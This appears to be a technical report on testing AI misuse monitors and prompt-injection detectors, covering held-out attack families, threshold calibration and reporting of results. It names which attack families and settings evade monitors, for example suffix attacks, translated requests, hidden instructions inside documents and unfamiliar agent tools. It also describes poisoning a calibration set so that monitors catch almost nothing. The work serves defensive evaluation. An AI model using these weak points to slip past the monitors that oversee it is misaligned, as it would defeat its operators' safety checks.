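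To look for signs that the probes used the source of a prompt as a shortcut, Fomin trained new ones on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into parts meant to have one meaning each. From the same features, a classifier had identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. If *wⱼ* is the weight a probe gives to feature *j*, and *wⱼ*⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the weight after retraining without dataset *i*, the feature's retention is:

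*rⱼ* = the smallest value of *wⱼ*⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *wⱼ* over all datasets *i*

A retention near 1 means the feature matters about as much whichever dataset is left out. A low or negative value means its usefulness depends on one dataset. With a cut-off of 0.5, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 were on Gemma-3-27B. The Llama count ranges from 7 to 28 with other reasonable cut-offs. Removing the 14 features changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

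Fomin also tried seven repairs, the last on Gemma-3-27B and the others on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Repair | Change in left-out accuracy, in points |
|---|---:|
| Train the monitor to hide the dataset's identity from a second classifier | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by 1 / square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
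| Give each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

These changes are in accuracy, so they can't be subtracted from a gap measured in AUROC. Fomin did not tune the repairs exhaustively, but none of them made much difference overall. Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions changed average accuracy by only 0.02 points. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, which would explain why removing them does harm.

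Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found a similar result with images. They trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight methods designed for unfamiliar domains, and no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. If a monitor does much worse on a left-out attack family than on known ones, changing the training method is unlikely to close the gap.

A simpler classifier was less accurate than the linear probe on left-out datasets, at 76.0% against 81.8%. It finds the centre of the attacks' activations and the centre of the harmless prompts' activations, then assigns each new prompt to the nearer one, allowing for the spread of the data. It caught 34.0% of LLMail, while the probe caught 71.4%. But it raised fewer false alarms on all five harmless datasets, so some of the difference may come from the two classifiers' decision thresholds. It also caught slightly more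 than the probe of InjecAgent and of AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests.

### Leaving out whole categories

Leaving out one dataset is an easy test if another dataset from the same category stays in training. Fomin therefore repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out whole categories.

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---:|---:|
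| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Hidden instructions | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Detection fell sharply only for harmful requests. The two datasets in that category, AdvBench and HarmBench, produce similar activations in the model, so training a probe on one helped it detect the other. Training on one dataset of jailbreaks or hidden instructions seems to have helped much less with the others in its category. Detection of LLMail rose by 9.9 points when training also excluded the other two datasets of hidden instructions. Leaving out all five harmless datasets together raised the false-positive rate from 5.8% to 9.5%.

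### Monitors that other people trained

An outsider testing a released monitor can't retrain it with one attack family left out, and may not know which attacks it was trained on. This complicates Fomin's comparison of two Meta monitors, PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard, with a probe that was trained on none of the test dataset. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, PromptGuard 2 caught 48.5% of jailbreaks and the probe caught 20.4%. At 3.0%, LlamaGuard caught 28.9% and the probe caught 55.6%. Meta's monitors may have been trained on some of the public data used in the test, in which case the test favoured them.

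Liu reports that one detector, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in documents, at a false-positive rate of 1%. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, it caught 2.1%. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data, so the BIPIA result was not a test on unseen data.

The search also found 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions in PIGuard's training data, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside longer tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks whose instructions it had trained on and 55.8% of those using the other nine. The comparison is rough because nine is a small sample, but it shows no sign that training on the instructions helped. The form of the whole input seems to have mattered more. A family can therefore count as unseen even when its attack text is in the training data, if the text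 reaches the monitor in a different setting.

### What carries over between techniques

A monitor can detect an unseen attack family only if that family has something in common with the families it was trained on. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, looked for common features in the activations of five open models. They applied 35 attack methods to the same 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict, before the model answered, whether each jailbreak would succeed. When the training data included every method, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on each model and over 80% of the time on three.

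The team then left out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Average accuracy ranged from about 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe, and many individual results were below chance. The best results came from Ministral-8B, which had no specific safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the model, though they allow that their probes may have missed a common feature.

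This is weaker evidence about misuse monitors than it appears, because a monitor doesn't need to predict whether an attack will work. A role-play and a cipher might succeed for unrelated reasons and still both contain a recognisable request for malware. Accuracy is also a harsh measure here because the methods' success rates varied widely. A probe that misestimated how often an unfamiliar method works could score below chance even if it ranked the attempts well.

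A monitor may also carry unwanted patterns over to new attack families. Probes by Wang and colleagues exceeded 98% accuracy on familiar data, but on Llama-3.1-8B a probe trained on one attack dataset caught only 41.7% of AdvBench and 29.0% of HarmBench. Fomin's probes on the same model were trained on many more datasets and caught 90.8% and 42.8%, respectively. These results are consistent with more varied training data helping, though the two set-ups also differ in other ways.

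Wang and colleagues tested what their probes had learned by having a language model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten requests. When the team also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly let through between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the requests in their training data more than the content. Such a probe can do well on a left-out family that uses the same phrasing, so builders should test it on harmless rewrites of the left-out attacks before concluding from a high detection rate that the probe detects harm.

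## Setting the alarm threshold and reading results family by family

Every detection rate in a left-out test depends on the threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the invented monitor's test copies caught between 30% and 96% of the left-out attacks, depending on the family. If the same thresholds produced false alarms on 5% of real traffic, the operator would probably have to raise them and lose some of those detections.

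### Taking a threshold from harmless scores

As in the left-out tests, builders usually set the threshold at a quantile of harmless scores, such as the score that 1% of harmless inputs exceed. If this calibration set is too small, the false-positive rate on new inputs can be far from 1%. With 10,000 calibration inputs, the rate on new inputs from the same source will fall between 0.8% and 1.2% about 95% of the time. With 200, only two inputs score above the threshold, and the range is 0.3% to 3.6%.

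Gao gives the smallest calibration set that can support a threshold at all. Suppose the builders use the highest calibration score as the threshold. It will be too low if all *m* calibration inputs happen to score below the true cut-off, which a share *α* of harmless inputs exceeds. If the inputs are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *α*)ᵐ. To keep that chance at or below *δ*, the builders need:

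*m* ≥ log *δ* / log(1 − *α*)

Setting *α* and *δ* both to 5% requires at least 59 harmless inputs, and lowering *α* to 1% raises the minimum to 299. Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for one agent benchmark, too few even for an *α* of 10%, and so set no threshold for it.

Another version of the method uses ranks. For a new input *x* and *n* calibration inputs, the builders compute:

*p(x)* = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least *s(x)*) / (*n* + 1)

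The monitor raises an alarm if *p(x)* ≤ *α*. Suppose the calibration inputs and a new harmless input are exchangeable, meaning that all orderings of them are equally probable. The new input is then equally likely to take any rank, so the chance of a false alarm is at most *α*.

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested this method on phishing e-mails in *ConformalGuard*, using 2,000 legitimate e-mails for calibration. One classifier, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, gave only 11 different scores. An ordinary threshold chosen for a 1% false-positive target flagged 4.0% of legitimate e-mails. The rank method flagged 0.8%, but detection fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, which gave ten different scores, detection fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. When there are so few different scores, the nearest threshold that meets the target may be far too strict. Averaging three varied GPT-4o runs gave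 105 different scores and raised detection to 73.2%, with 0.5% false positives.

The rank method's guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. Gao's guarantee holds for all but a small share of them. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that this requires a stricter threshold and usually more data. Both guarantees assume that the calibration data resemble real traffic.

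### When real traffic differs from the calibration set

If harmless traffic changes, the rank method's bound rises from *α* to *α* + *ε*, where *ε* is the total variation distance between the old and new traffic. This distance is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any one set of inputs. With a distance of 0.1, the bound for a 1% target rises to 11%.

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how far real rates drift from the target. They tested a linear probe and three other monitors that read a model's internals:

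- MTK checks which labelled examples a prompt's activations most resemble at each layer.
- GradSafe compares gradients, the changes that training on a prompt would make to the model, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations.

They added a baseline that flags text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. They ran all five on four open chat models and twelve attack families.

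The team set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, the collection of everyday instructions. They then measured the false-positive rate on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which holds messages from real chatbot users. MTK wrongly flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of them, depending on the language model. The table gives the results for all five monitors on Llama-2, with detection averaged over the twelve families.

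| Monitor | False positives, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | False positives, ToxicChat threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 25.2% |

The thresholds set on Dolly were too low for real users, which also made detection look better. With those thresholds, MTK seemed to beat the linear probe by a point, but with thresholds set on other ToxicChat prompts, it fell 13.5 points behind.

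With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could have produced a rate of up to about 9%, but most results exceeded that. MTK also did better when the team calibrated it on an equally small set of ToxicChat prompts, so set size doesn't explain the problem. Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts. For MTK and the linear probe, one reason may be that their training examples included other Dolly prompts. Thresholds carried over better, though still imperfectly, between ToxicChat and WildChat, another collection of real conversations.

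A threshold can also fail when the developer updates the model whose activations a probe reads. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and their 1% false-positive thresholds fixed through 18 tests of such updates. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the test where the rate fell by more than half, detection dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. Seven of the ten increases came from updates that turned a base model into a chat model. The researchers ran these chat models without their usual chat formatting, which may have enlarged the effect.

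Builders can check for this drift by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model, and correct it by taking a new quantile. In the nine tests where Shire and Kim report this repair, it brought the average false-positive rate within 2% of its target (for example, 1.02% for a 1% target). It didn't always restore detection, which in one case was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the repair.

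The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. With 1,000 of them, a 1% threshold is near the tenth-highest score, so an attacker who adds ten high-scoring harmful prompts can raise the threshold above the score of every harmless prompt. After this attack, the probes caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

### How a high AUROC can hide missed attacks

A high AUROC can also hide poor detection of a single family. The two copies of the invented monitor that did worst were tested on families G and H. Suppose the 10,000 harmless inputs have the same spread of scores in both copies, and the 1% threshold is 0.90.

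| Score | Harmless inputs | Family G | Family H |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Above 0.95 | 10 | 2 | 25 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 90 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 200 | 46 | 5 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 1,700 | 2 | 15 |
| Below 0.50 | 8,000 | 0 | 50 |
| AUROC (same row counts as a tie) | | 0.986 | 0.681 |

At a threshold of 0.90, the copies catch 52% of G and 30% of H, as before. If the operator could accept false alarms on only 0.1% of harmless inputs, the threshold would have to rise to 0.95. The copies would then catch only 2% of G, despite its AUROC of 0.986, but still 25% of H. If the operator could accept false alarms on 3% of harmless inputs, the copies would catch 98% of G and 35% of H.

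Tehabsim and colleagues found real cases like G. On Llama-3, MTK caught only 0.2% of prompts from the suffix attack SAA, even though its AUROC for them was 0.918. Most SAA prompts scored higher than most harmless prompts, but lower than the top few per cent of harmless prompts. On Llama-2, raising the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection of SAA from 11.4% to 100%.

Of the 16 combinations of an internal monitor and a language model, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20%. Nine still did when SAA was excluded, mostly because of requests translated into Zulu.

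At a nominal 1% false-positive rate, no internal monitor caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the twelve families. The linear probe reached that figure on Llama-3, with an average AUROC of 0.938. MTK had a higher AUROC on the same model, 0.962, but caught only 17.4%. The perplexity baseline had an average AUROC of 0.595, yet it caught every attack in the SAA family, whose suffixes look like random text. A monitor with a poor average can therefore be a useful second check for one family, though its false alarms add to the total.

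### Ranking failures and threshold failures

Families G and H need different fixes. H is a ranking failure, because most of its attacks score no higher than ordinary harmless inputs. Moving the threshold can't separate those attacks from the harmless inputs, so the builders need better training data, different features or another monitor.

G is a threshold failure, because its attacks score above nearly all harmless inputs but often below the threshold. If the false-positive rate is lower than intended, the builders can lower the threshold and catch more attacks without exceeding the planned rate. If the rate is already on target, they have to accept more alarms, perhaps by sending them to a second monitor, or retrain the monitor to score harmless inputs lower.

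Choosing the best threshold in hindsight, using the test labels, is one way to tell the failures apart. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) did this for prompt-injection detectors, using harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for attacks. For one fine-tuned classifier, every threshold that caught at least half the attacks had a false-positive rate of at least 15.5%, so a better way of choosing the threshold could not have fixed the problem.

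Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested four detectors on instructions hidden in documents. The instructions hijacked the model's output without asking for anything harmful, such as by telling it to answer in emoji. Three detectors were released classifiers, and the fourth was Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that judged each input. Biswas set a 1% threshold on ordinary prompts and used the same threshold for the documents, then tried resetting the classifiers' thresholds on harmless documents.

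| Detector | AUROC | False positives, old threshold | Attacks missed, old threshold | Attacks missed, re-set threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.424 | 39.7% | 69.3% | 99.3% |
| PromptGuard 2, larger version | 0.625 | 14.5% | 69.3% | 96.0% |
| PromptGuard 2, smaller version | 0.585 | 2.7% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 0.909 | 0.1% | 80.5% | Not tested |

The three classifiers show ranking failures. Resetting the threshold to cut their false positives to 1% left them detecting almost no attacks. Biswas blames their reliance on harmful wording. For example, ProtectAI v2 gave harmless-sounding hijack instructions an average score of 0.523 on their own but 0.070 inside a document. The proposed fix is to train detectors to recognise planted instructions whatever their content.

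Biswas blames the judge's failure entirely on its threshold. The judge's false-positive rate was 0.1%, well below the target, so there was room to lower the threshold. But family G shows that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee good detection at a 1% false-positive rate, so a lower threshold may not catch all the attacks the judge missed.

Each classifier's score is meant to be the probability of an attack, but the attacks the classifiers missed had average scores of only about 0.001 to 0.007. An operator who sent uncertain cases to a human reviewer would therefore not have sent these. The scores were low partly because a missed attack must score below the threshold, and the thresholds were only 0.004 to 0.028. Biswas also ran the hidden instructions against two language models. About four in ten worked, and the ones the classifiers missed worked about as often as the ones they caught.

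Calibration error, a standard check on a detector's confidence, can also be low when the detector misses attacks. It measures how far scores differ from the actual share of attacks among inputs with similar scores. On a set of hidden scams and misinformation, the larger PromptGuard 2 had an error of 0.062 overall but 0.907 on the attacks alone. The set held 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so the harmless ones dominated the overall figure. A detector that gave every document a score of 0.07 would have an overall error close to zero, but its scores couldn't separate attacks from harmless documents.

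### Agents with unfamiliar tools

Monitors for AI agents can also fail when the agent gets new tools. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained detectors on tool-call records to recognise sessions in which a planted instruction had redirected the agent. They set each threshold to flag 80% of the training attacks, which leaves the false-positive rate uncontrolled. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions contained an attack, only 7.6% of its alarms would be genuine. It wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of deliberately difficult harmless ones, so its overall false-positive rate depends heavily on the mix of the two.

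To imitate new tools, the researchers hid tool names during testing.

| What the detector reads | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False positives, all tools known | False positives, no tools known |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Behaviour, such as the number of calls | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Behaviour and the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

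The best detector on familiar tools became the worst on unknown ones, and the ranking began to change when about half the tool calls involved unknown tools. This happened mainly because the detectors had never trained on an unknown tool. When the researchers hid a fifth of the tool names during training, the sequence detector's false-positive rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%, and its AUROC with no known tools rose to 0.794.

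Re-setting the threshold helped less in a harder test that left out a whole domain, such as e-mail or coding. Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabelled sessions to restore the old alarm rate, and the second detector's false-positive rate fell from 50–72% to 22–31%. But if 2% of the sessions held attacks, the sequence detector would have caught only 12–27% of the attacks.

None of these detectors did better than chance on AgentDojo, a different benchmark. AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request, reached an AUROC of 0.930 there with an open model but flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions.

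### What a results table should contain

A results table should give the false-positive rate on fresh harmless inputs, the detection rate for each family, sample sizes and intervals. The table for the invented monitor's eight test copies would look like this if each copy flagged 100 of the harmless inputs.

| Test data | Flagged | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless inputs, each copy | 100 of 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.8–1.2% |
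| Family A | 96 of 100 | 96% | 90–98% |
| Family B | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86–97% |
| Family C | 91 of 100 | 91% | 84–95% |
| Family D | 88 of 100 | 88% | 80–93% |
| Family E | 84 of 100 | 84% | 76–90% |
| Family F | 71 of 100 | 71% | 61–79% |
| Family G | 52 of 100 | 52% | 42–62% |
| Family H | 30 of 100 | 30% | 22–40% |

These are Wilson intervals, a standard choice for proportions, and they assume independent attacks. A hundred rewordings of one request aren't independent, so their interval should be much wider. Small families also produce wide intervals. In the smallest persuasion sample that Tehabsim and colleagues used, MTK detected 14 of 19 attacks on Llama-2, which gives an interval of 51% to 88%.

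The table should describe the harmless inputs, ideally with a row for each source. It should indicate whether they were also used to set the threshold, as in Liu's tests at 1%, because this favours the detectors. It should also define what counts as one false alarm. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks, because one flagged output is enough to stop a task.

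Reporting detection rates at slightly higher and lower thresholds would reveal families like G. Reporting results from several training runs also helps, since MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% when Tehabsim and colleagues redrew its reference examples. The intervals in the table don't include variation from the threshold, the training run, or the choice of families, though the rates for the eight families differ far more than chance within any one family would explain.

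## Deciding which families the released monitor trains on

The eight test copies never go into service. They measure how well the training method copes with unfamiliar families, and the builders still have to decide what the released monitor trains on. They have three options:

- Permanent withholding: the released monitor never trains on one or more families, which stay available as a test.
- Full retraining: the builders run the leave-one-family-out test, put the copies aside and train the released monitor on all eight families.
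- Sealed final test: the builders keep one family out of training and tuning, test the nearly finished monitor on it once, then add it to the training data and retrain.

### The cost of withholding a family

Suppose the builders train a monitor on all eight families and choose its settings as they did for the copies. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it catches 759 of 800 fresh attacks, or 94.9%, compared with 90% under default settings.

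| Family | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Detection when trained on | 98% | 97% | 97% | 96% | 95% | 94% | 92% | 90% | 94.9% |
| Detection when left out | 96% | 93% | 91% | 88% | 84% | 71% | 52% | 30% | 75.6% |
| Cost of withholding, in points | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 23 | 40 | 60 | 19.3 |

Withholding a family from training lowers detection of that family by 19 percentage points on average. For H, the drop is 60 points, so the monitor would miss 70 of every 100 H attacks instead of 10. Overall detection would fall only from 94.9% to 87.4% if real attacks were spread evenly over the eight families, but an attacker who discovers the gap can use H every time.

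The builders can't avoid this loss by withholding an easy family. Withholding A loses only two points because a monitor trained on the other seven can already catch it, so a test on A reveals little about how the monitor would handle a really new attack.

How many attacks a monitor misses from a family left out of training also depends on the monitor's design. Kramár and colleagues left very long prompts out of training because they were expensive to process. A standard attention probe, which weights each token by its learned importance, then missed 87.9% of attacks placed in long prompts full of code. Training on long prompts cut this to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive. The probe they selected instead averages over short windows of tokens and takes the highest average. It missed only 3.0% of these attacks without training on any long prompts. But the new design made little difference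 for attacks rewritten as narratives, where the standard probe missed 43.4%, only a point more than the selected probe.

Permanent withholding lets the builders test the same monitor they release. But a test copy trained without H provides nearly the same evidence, and the builders can then release a monitor trained on H that catches 90% of its attacks. Permanent withholding therefore makes sense mainly when training on a family is impractical, or when its attacks no longer work on the AI model that the monitor protects.

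### What the test copies measure

Retraining on all the families avoids the drawbacks of withholding some, but nobody has tested the resulting monitor on an unfamiliar family. The 75.6% average comes from eight other monitors. It measures how well the training procedure works, meaning the method for choosing data, settings and a threshold.

This is a general property of cross-validation. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, distinguish the error of the model fitted to the data at hand from the average error of models fitted to other datasets of the same size from the same population. They prove that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error more accurately than the error of the model at hand. If two teams fitted such regressions to data with the same inputs but different random noise in the outcomes, each team could estimate its own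 model's error just as well from the other team's cross-validation result.

The proof doesn't cover misuse monitors, and the distinction matters little when there are many more observations than parameters. But the builders have few independent observations of how the monitor handles new techniques. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, explain that 600 brain recordings from 30 people count as only 30 independent observations when estimating how well a classifier will do on new people. By the same reasoning, 800 attacks from eight families provide only eight independent observations of how a monitor handles new families.

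The gap between the copies and the release has several parts. Let *Dₖ* be the average detection rate on unfamiliar families for monitors that this procedure trains on *k* families. Let *d* be the rate for the one monitor that the builders release, and *T* any boost from tuning on the same folds that produce the estimate. Then:

average over the copies − *d* = (*D*₇ − *D*₈) + (*D*₈ − *d*) + *T* + chance

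The first part, *D*₇ − *D*₈, is usually negative because each copy trains on seven families and the released monitor trains on eight. This makes the estimate too low. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) defines the bias of cross-validation as this difference in performance between training on the smaller set and training on the full set. *Bootstrap Bias Corrected Cross Validation applied to Super Learning* (2020) tested this explanation on artificial data. Cross-validation gave a lower AUROC than the model trained on the whole sample achieved on unseen data. New models trained on 90% of the sample gave results much closer to the cross-validation estimate, so the smaller training sets explained most of the bias.

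Adding an attack family differs from adding examples of the same kind, however, and can make the monitor worse. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, detection of one dataset of hidden instructions rose when training excluded two related datasets. The builders can estimate the effect of adding a family by also training copies of the monitor on six families. If going from six families to seven raises detection of unfamiliar families by two points, adding an eighth will probably raise it by about two points or less.

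The second part, *D*₈ − *d*, can be positive or negative, because the released monitor may be better or worse than the average monitor the procedure produces. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points. Choosing the run with the lowest validation loss, rather than a typical one, lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average. The best design beat a simple linear probe by 0.039, so the design mattered more than the choice of run. Individual runs still varied substantially, which is a reason to repeat the released monitor's training and compare the results on familiar families.

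The builders also have to be careful with confidence intervals, which can be too narrow when computed from cross-validation results. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 observations and 1,000 features, standard 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%. This happened because cross-validation uses every data point for both training and testing, so the results from different folds are correlated. The detection rates of the eight copies aren't independent either, because any two copies share six of their seven training families.

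### How repeated use wears out a test

The tuning boost *T* makes the estimate too high. The hypothetical builders avoided its simplest form by choosing each copy's settings inside its fold. But if they notice that the monitor does badly on H, redesign it to do better and rerun the test, H has influenced the design even though no copy tested on H has trained on it.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how large this effect can be. The experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. A simulated analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlation in the training set. It scored over 63% on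 the holdout set. Checking features against the holdout was enough to make it useless for the final test.

They also give a limit on how fast a holdout wears out. Suppose a test has a probability *β* of giving a misleading result for a monitor fixed in advance. If the builders have already used *k* yes-or-no answers from the same test data to shape the monitor, the probability is at most:

2ᵏ*β*

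With *β* at 0.1%, the limit is 3.2% after five answers. After ten, it exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything. An exact count of detections among 100 attacks has 101 possible values, so it can reveal as much as nearly seven yes-or-no answers. These figures describe the worst case, and most tests become unreliable more slowly.

Dwork and colleagues propose a program called Thresholdout that controls the analyst's access to the holdout. When the training and holdout results are close, the program returns only the training result. When they differ, it returns the holdout result with random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within about four points of the true accuracy.

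Thresholdout is a poor fit for left-out families. A monitor usually does much worse on them than on its training data, so nearly every question would use up some of the budget. A simpler precaution is to give the test data to someone outside the team, who reports only whether the monitor reached a level agreed in advance.

Correcting for the boost afterwards is also difficult. *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation* (2009) estimates the boost by taking the gap in each fold between the error at the chosen setting and the lowest error at any setting, then averaging these gaps. With attack families, this can correct far too much. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the probe position with the better average over LLMail and HarmBench also did better on LLMail, but the other position did 22 points better on HarmBench. The gaps are therefore 0 and 22 points, and the method would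 subtract 11 points from the better average, even though differences this large probably reflect the datasets rather than luck.

Permanent withholding does worst under repeated use. If the builders test every new version on the same withheld family and act on the results, the evidence becomes less reliable while users remain less protected. Full retraining has a milder problem, since each round of changes based on the fold results can add to *T*. A sealed final test avoids the problem as long as the builders use each sealed family only once.

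### What developers have kept out of training

Kramár and colleagues kept four of their nine kinds of test data out of training, validation and threshold setting: long harmless prompts, attacks in long prompts, public jailbreaks and the narrative attacks. However, they compared 16 classifiers on the test data before choosing which probe to study further, so the chosen probe's results may be slightly too good.

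Cunningham and colleagues split their data by attacker instead of by technique. They tested classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers whose work was not in the training data. This test measures how the classifiers handle new attackers, but those attackers may have used techniques already in the training data. The team also used this test set to choose the weights for combining pairs of classifiers. The resulting bias is probably small, because they tuned only one number for each pair and equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair.

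They then invited people to attack the finished system. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, the testers found one serious vulnerability. Unlike a test on a sealed family, this kind of test examines the system that the developer intends to use, lets attackers respond to it, and requires no gap in the training data. But the result depends on who attacks. For an earlier version, testers in the bounty programme found no jailbreak that produced fully detailed answers to every target question, while experts outside the programme found jailbreaks that worked across most questions.

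Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on all their main data sources and tested it on unfamiliar data from elsewhere. With the thresholds fixed, the probe caught 78.7% of harmful requests in CyberSecEval, a public benchmark, compared with 93.1% of harmful passages in their own test data. Some of this drop may come from the format, since the benchmark contains isolated requests and the training data contains long sessions.

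Their test on recorded jailbreaks was less independent, because the attacks came from an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, which had also supplied some of the training data. Even so, the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested. Without the probe, 77 had at least one successful attack. Builders who buy attacks from a company should therefore get their final test from someone else.

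### When a sealed family is worth its cost

Users lose little from a sealed final test, because the sealed family joins the training data before release. But the test leaves one family fewer for the folds, so each fold's copy of the monitor trains on six families instead of seven. It also delays the release while the builders retrain the monitor, set a new threshold and repeat the tests on harmless inputs and familiar attacks. The released monitor again differs slightly from the one they tested. Bates and colleagues find that refitting a model after this kind of test adds some uncertainty, but too little to matter in practice in the cases they study. Adding a family could matter more when there are only eight.

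The bigger limitation is that one family is a very small sample. The builders would have measured a detection rate between 84% and 96% if they had sealed A, B, C, D or E, but only 52% or 30% if they had sealed G or H. Only F, at 71%, is within five points of the 75.6% average. Collecting 10,000 attacks from the sealed family would make the rate for that family more precise, but no more representative of other families.

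A poor result is also hard to interpret. If the eight families are exchangeable, the sealed one has a one-in-eight chance of being the hardest, so a detection rate below all seven others could be bad luck rather than a fault in the tuning. The builders should choose the sealed family at random before they see any results, and seal any closely related families with it. If they redesign the monitor after a bad result, they need another sealed family for the next test.

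For most builders, full retraining is the better choice, with the test copies as evidence. A sealed family is worth adding in three situations.

One is heavy tuning. If the builders have spent months changing the monitor in response to the left-out results, they no longer know how much of the average is *T*. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes using one environment only to choose settings and another for the final test. Builders of a monitor could likewise tune on one family and leave another untouched until the final test.

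Public benchmarks can also leak into training data, as happened with PIGuard. Leaving a family out of the builders' own training data doesn't help if its attacks have already come in through a purchased dataset or the language model they build the monitor on. In that case, the sealed family should consist of newly written attacks that nobody has published or sent to an outside service.

The last is a rehearsal of the organisation's response to a new technique. A developer may have more than one chance to catch an attack. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic describes classifiers that block harmful uses in real time and more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks offline. To test such a system, a separate team could send attacks from the sealed family through a private copy of the service and measure how long the staff take to notice them, collect examples and retrain the monitor.

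With H as the sealed family, the monitor would miss 70 of the first 100 attacks, but the other 30 would raise alarms that might let reviewers recognise the technique. The staff would then retrain the monitor and check how many of the attacks it detects and how often it flags harmless inputs in the same form. Akhi's monitor, for example, began to flag most harmless encoded prompts after retraining on a few encoded attacks. A rehearsal can reveal a mistake like that before the staff make it under pressure, even if the sealed family doesn't resemble the next real attack.

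## Choosing between more families and more examples of each

Builders also have to decide which attacks to collect. With a budget for 1,000 prompts, they can gather 200 examples from each of five families or 20 from each of fifty. The first collection has more depth (examples per family), and the second has more breadth (families covered). Builders can mostly settle the choice for test data with simple arithmetic, but for training data they have to rely on experiments.

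### Test data

Suppose a test covers *K* families, with *m* attacks from each, and the builders want the average detection rate over all the families that attackers might use. Their estimate can miss that average because they happened to pick easy or hard families, or because they happened to pick easy or hard attacks within each family. If the families are a random sample and the attacks within each family are independent, the variance of the estimate is:

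variance = *V*₁ / *K* + *V*₂ / (*Km*)

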